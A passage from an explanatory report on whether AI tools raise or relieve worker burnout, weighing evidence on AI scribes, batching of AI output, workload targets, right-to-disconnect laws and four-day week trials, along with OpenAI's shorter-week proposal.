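#### Who chooses to use AI

Selection may have made AI look harmful in Finland and protective in UKG's survey, which could explain much of the disagreement between surveys.

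The Lukac and Afshar trials randomly assigned who got an AI scribe first, so doctors' own choices about using one can't explain the results. But the Afshar trial, in Wisconsin, only accepted people willing to use AI, so its results may not hold for doctors who are forced to. Both trials also tested only scribes. The Copilot trial tested a general office assistant but didn't measure burnout. The evidence that AI relieves burnout is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI causes it, but only for AI that writes medical notes.

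#### Weeks or years

Most of the medical studies lasted between one and six months. Burnout develops from lasting stress, and the Stanford index covers only the past two weeks, so these studies may have measured a temporary improvement after workers started using a new tool. Langer and Kluge warn that short-term relief can lead to problems later, for example if people lose skills they no longer practise. They call for studies that follow the same workers for longer.

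Expectations also take time to rise. Saving 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments frees about enough time for one more short visit. If clinics start scheduling that visit, doctors will lose the time they saved and have another patient to worry about. Clinicians in Rotenstein's study saw only slightly more patients, but some had used a scribe for just six weeks when data collection ended.

In the Wisconsin trial, the effect on burnout did not noticeably fade over 24 weeks. The health system has since given the scribe to 556 clinicians and wants to reach 800. It routinely collected burnout scores before the trial, so it could check whether early users still feel better after two years and compare them with colleagues who are still waiting for the scribe.

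## Changes that could keep workloads down

A clinic whose doctors save 16 minutes a day with an AI scribe can fill that time with another patient or leave it free. Other employers have the same choice, and most proposals for keeping workloads down are about who makes that choice. Some would change the habits of workers and teams, while others would change targets, contracts or laws. Researchers have studied shorter working weeks and the right to disconnect in some detail, though not as responses to AI. Proposals that deal with AI directly are almost untested.

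### "AI practice"

Ranganathan and Ye recommend that companies develop an "AI practice", or shared habits for how and when to use the tools. Ye told Counts that the practice has three parts. Intentional pauses are short, structured moments before a major decision, when someone raises a counterargument or explains how the choice serves the organization's goals. Sequencing means handling non-urgent AI output in batches and protecting periods of focused work, instead of reacting to each result as it arrives. Human grounding means setting aside time to check in and talk with colleagues.

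A pause could slow task expansion, because it gives people a chance to ask whether a new task is worth doing. Sequencing reduces switching between tasks, and grounding restores some of the contact people lose when they ask a chatbot instead of a colleague. An invented day for a product manager with two agents might look like this:

| Time | Activity | Part of AI practice |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Team check-in on what each person will give to AI and who will check it | Grounding |
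| 9:15 | Writes a product plan with the agents' notifications off | Sequencing |
| 11:15 | Reads both agents' output and gives new instructions | Sequencing |
| 12:00 | Lunch with a colleague, AI tools closed | Grounding |
| 13:00 | Hears the best argument against a new feature before approving it | Pause |
| 15:30 | Reads the second batch of output | Sequencing |
| 17:00 | Goes home; anything the agents finish overnight waits until 11:15 | Sequencing |

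The main drawback of sequencing is that agents sit idle. An agent that finishes at 9:30 does nothing until 11:15. That hardly matters if each task takes hours, but an agent that needs a decision every 15 minutes would get only two decisions a day. Sequencing should therefore become easier as agents become able to work alone for longer.

No published study seems to have tested the package. The closest evidence on batching concerns email. In *Checking Email Less Frequently Reduces Stress* (2015), the psychologists Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn asked 124 adults to check their email only three times a day for one week, and as often as they liked for another. Participants reported less stress in the week with the limit. A company with 20 teams could test AI practice by introducing it in ten teams chosen at random, then comparing their exhaustion and finished work with those of the other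 ten after six months.

AI practice also doesn't change targets. If the product manager's boss expects work that takes 50 hours a week, reading the output in batches won't make it fit into 40, and she'll probably give up the check-ins first. If she stops at five, she may also look less committed than a colleague who sends prompts until ten. Ye addresses her advice to organizations rather than simply asking workers for self-control, but a company could follow all of it and still raise everyone's targets.

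### Targets, checking time and agents

To keep higher output from turning into higher expectations, an employer could promise not to raise targets for a year after introducing AI, unlike the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output. The analyst who used to write 20 reports in 40 hours would still owe 20, but she would finish them in 28 hours. Her employer would also learn how long a report takes with AI before setting a new target.

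The promise may not stop workers from slowing down towards the end of the year if they expect their speed to determine the new target. It also does little about voluntary work. At the Berkeley company, managers would have had to stop treating last month's extra tasks as part of the job.

Targets should also include time for checking, or the analyst's manager may expect 40 reports a week when there is time for only 28. They should also count the time engineers spend repairing colleagues' AI-written code. An engineer who spends six hours of a 40-hour week on repairs has 34 hours left for her own projects, so assigning her 40 hours of projects means six hours of overtime. Recording this time for a few weeks would probably be enough to set targets, since permanent time sheets would add work too.

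Limiting how many agents one person supervises would protect their attention. California similarly limits nurses to five patients each on a general surgical ward and two in intensive care. But agents differ more than patients on the same ward. Six agents that each need a decision every two hours cause three interruptions an hour, while two that each need one every ten minutes cause 12. Limiting interruptions would make more sense than limiting agents, though it would be harder to enforce.

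None of these three rules seems to have been tested, and few if any published union agreements contain them. Existing law more often gives workers a say. In Germany, works councils elected by employees must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. This requirement covers many AI tools but doesn't let the councils veto output targets. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also proposes giving workers a formal say in how employers use AI, and the full paper suggests limits on uses that intensify workloads.

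The Australian state of New South Wales went further in February 2026, when its parliament passed the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026*. According to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*, this brings AI and algorithms directly into Australian workplace safety law for the first time. Employers must consider whether using such systems to allocate work creates "excessive or unreasonable workloads". Union officials with an entry permit can demand help to inspect a system if they suspect a violation.

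The law left its start date to a later proclamation, so there is no evidence yet of its effects. It also doesn't define "excessive". It clearly applies to an algorithm that gives a warehouse worker too many orders. It's less clear how it would apply to a designer who takes up coding on her own, because nobody allocated that work to her. A broader clause, which requires employers to ensure their use of AI doesn't endanger workers' health, might cover her.

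### The right to disconnect

A right to disconnect allows employees to ignore work messages outside working hours. It is meant to reduce evening work prompted by managers, colleagues or clients. *Who Benefits From Right-to-Disconnect Legislation in Europe?* (Regier, 2026) compares the rules in five countries and estimates their effects on well-being.

| Country | Start | What employers have to do | Estimated effect on well-being |
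|---|---|---|---|
| France | January 2017 | With 50 or more employees, negotiate terms, or write a charter if talks fail | Positive |
| Belgium | March 2018 | With 50 or more employees (20 since 2023), negotiate terms | Positive |
| Spain | December 2018 | Adopt a policy | None or negative |
| Ireland | April 2021 | Nothing binding; a code of practice offers guidance | None or negative |
| Portugal | January 2022 | Avoid contacting employees outside working hours | None or negative |

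Regier used survey answers from private-sector employees in jobs that people can often do remotely, and compared changes in these countries with changes in countries without such rules. Happiness rose by an average of 0.20 standard deviations, a small effect, while life satisfaction and health didn't change significantly. The gain in happiness falls to almost zero if Regier averages the results by group of countries instead of by time since the rules began.

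Regier attributes the better results in France and Belgium to their strong collective bargaining. That is plausible, but five countries are too few to rule out other explanations, and the pandemic began partway through the period the data cover. Ireland and Portugal had only one survey after the rules took effect. Regier found no significant change in working hours, but the estimate is so imprecise that the study could have missed a real reduction.

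*Right to disconnect* (2023), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, has more direct evidence on evening work. Eurofound surveyed employees in Belgium, France, Italy and Spain. Those at companies with a right-to-disconnect policy were no less likely to receive messages outside working hours, or to answer them. But 14% of them worked extra hours because someone had contacted them, compared with 19% at companies without a policy. Fewer of them reported stress or anxiety (28% against 38%). Companies that adopt such policies may treat their staff better in other ways, so the policies may not explain these differences. Only half of the employees at companies with a policy knew of anything their employer had done to implement it.

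The most common reason for extra hours was unfinished work, which 37% of workers mentioned. A right to ignore messages doesn't help with that, and it does little to stop an employee from prompting an AI tool at nine in the evening, because nobody contacted her. Her employer could hold back AI agents' notifications until the morning, as some companies already do with email. It is unclear whether an agent's question at nine would count as contact from the employer under Portugal's law.

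CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Right to Disconnect Laws Good for Companies?* (2025) reports that profitability rose slightly after right-to-disconnect laws took effect, and rose more where companies could be fined. In it, three University of Pittsburgh researchers summarize their study of listed companies in 28 countries. Employers sometimes argue the opposite, that these laws make companies less efficient. In Ontario, Canada, employees also rated their work-life balance higher after a 2021 law. The researchers didn't measure evening work, so they can't tell whether people actually disconnected.

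### A four-day week

A four-day week limits total hours, regardless of what causes the extra work. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* describes the usual model as "100–80–100", meaning 100% of the performance in 80% of the hours for 100% of the pay. This differs from working 40 hours over four longer days.

To produce as much in four days as in five, people have to produce 25% more per hour. AI alone would rarely save enough time. AI users reported saving an average of about an hour and a half a week, but a four-day week requires saving eight. The rest has to come from cancelling meetings, dropping unimportant tasks or working faster. The scientists who reported saving nearly seven hours a week would come much closer.

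#### OpenAI's proposal

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper that includes a proposal for shorter working weeks. NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains* quotes the company's call for incentives for employers and unions to run trials of a 32-hour, four-day week "with no loss in pay". Output and service levels would have to stay constant during a trial. Employers would then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can save up, or both.

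Keeping output constant is the most important condition, because it rules out the rebound effect. An employer that filled the free day with new tasks would no longer be running the trial OpenAI describes. But OpenAI doesn't insist on shorter hours. Its list of 20 ideas also includes better benefits and higher pay as ways to share the gains.

The web page for OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 for work on them. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible recipients, but it had not reported any trial of a shorter working week.

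*Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) compares the proposal with the views of Jamie Dimon, head of JPMorgan Chase, so the idea has some support outside AI companies. Critics in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) see OpenAI's paper as a cover for avoiding regulation. They may be right about OpenAI's motives, but a four-day week could still work.

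#### The trial in six countries

The largest study of a four-day week, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers’ Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025), covers 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The organizations had about eight weeks to reorganize their work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings, and then tried shorter hours at full pay for six months. The comparison group had 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal hours. Soon, a company that sells scheduling software, summarizes the main figures in *What Did the Four-Day Week Trials Actually Measure?*

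| Average | Before | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout (1 to 5), trial companies | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| Burnout (1 to 5), comparison companies | 2.90 | 2.94 |
| Weekly hours, trial companies | 39.2 | 34.0 |
| Weekly hours, comparison companies | 38.9 | 39.2 |

Burnout fell by 0.44 points, or 11% of the scale's range. Job satisfaction, mental health and physical health also improved. Hours fell by 13%, short of the planned 20%.

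The companies volunteered, so the results probably look better than they would elsewhere. Fan told Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, that the companies were likely more confident than others that a four-day week could work for them. A company with too few staff or an impatient customer would have been less likely to sign up. The researchers write that they probably overestimated the effect.

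Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* shows that the journal first rejected the study after reviewers objected that it had no comparison group. The researchers then recruited the 12 comparison companies, which had attended an information session about the trials but hadn't joined. This improved the study because both groups had shown an interest in shorter hours. But the 12 companies may have stayed out because they were already struggling, and Soon notes that all of them were in the United States.

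Employees also rated their own burnout, and they may have exaggerated the benefits to keep the day off. One reviewer pointed out that the questionnaire, adapted from the Copenhagen inventory, mainly measures exhaustion, and the researchers offered to rename the result "emotional exhaustion". Employees also reported their own hours. The researchers explained that company records usually show 40 hours for salaried staff however long they work. The Danish payroll records probably have the same problem.

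It's not clear how much of the improvement came from the shorter hours. Employees who cut their week by eight hours or more improved the most, but companies that made large cuts in hours did no better than companies that made small ones. Reorganizing the work may have helped by itself. If so, a company could get some of the benefit by cancelling unnecessary meetings, without giving employees a day off.

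The benefits lasted for at least 12 months, and more than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week, which suggests that employers were satisfied. But Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* points out that the study didn't analyse company-wide productivity, so it can't confirm that people did 100% of the work in less time.

Other studies found similar benefits. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a review of shorter hours at full pay, found better mental health in nine of the 11 studies that measured it, and no significant harm in any. UKRI's *A four-day working week improves mental and physical health* reports that 71% of employees in a British trial with 61 companies were less burnt out at the end. That trial had no comparison group, and some of its companies are probably also in Fan's sample.

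These results don't show whether a shorter week would stop AI from adding work, since an employee could still send prompts on her day off. Fan suggested to Dolan that governments could offer tax credits to companies that accept random assignment. Trials like those OpenAI proposes could use this design and record how much each company uses AI.

### Who should get the saved time

Employers can reasonably object that they get little from buying AI tools if all the saved time goes to workers. If the analyst writes her 20 reports in 28 hours for the same pay, each report costs as much in wages as before, and her employer also pays for the software. If she writes 28 reports instead, the wage cost of each falls by 29%. The employer can use the savings to raise pay, lower prices or expand. An employee who struggles to pay rent may well prefer a raise to Fridays off.

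Competition strengthens this argument. A company that shortens its workweek may lose customers to a rival that cuts prices instead. Some workplaces also have to stay open. A hospital that cuts its receptionists' week from 40 hours to 32 needs a quarter more of them to cover the same shifts, however good its software is.

But the promise of higher pay helps workers only if employers keep it, and the Danish workers seem to have received no extra pay for their new tasks. Fan's results also suggest that employers can benefit from shorter hours, because resignations fell at the trial companies, but the researchers haven't published a full analysis of the resignations.

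Supporters of shorter hours also argue that workers who gain nothing from AI have less reason to adopt it. *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), by the sociologist Donald Roy, describes a similar problem among machinists, who held back their output because they expected management to cut the rate per piece if they earned too much. A payroll clerk who works out how to do a six-hour task in two hours has the same reason to keep quiet about it.

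This argument is weaker for adopting AI than for being honest about the time it saves. Employees at the Berkeley company used AI without being told to, and Danish workers used chatbots without earning more. People may use a tool because it makes a dull task easier or because they're afraid of falling behind. They have much less reason to tell their manager how much time it saves.

The analyst and her employer could split the gain. If she wrote 24 reports a week, she would work 33.6 hours. Her employer would get 20% more reports for the same wages, and she would have 6.4 more hours to herself. To agree to this, her manager has to know that a report takes 1.4 hours, and the analyst is more likely to tell her manager if she can keep some of the time.
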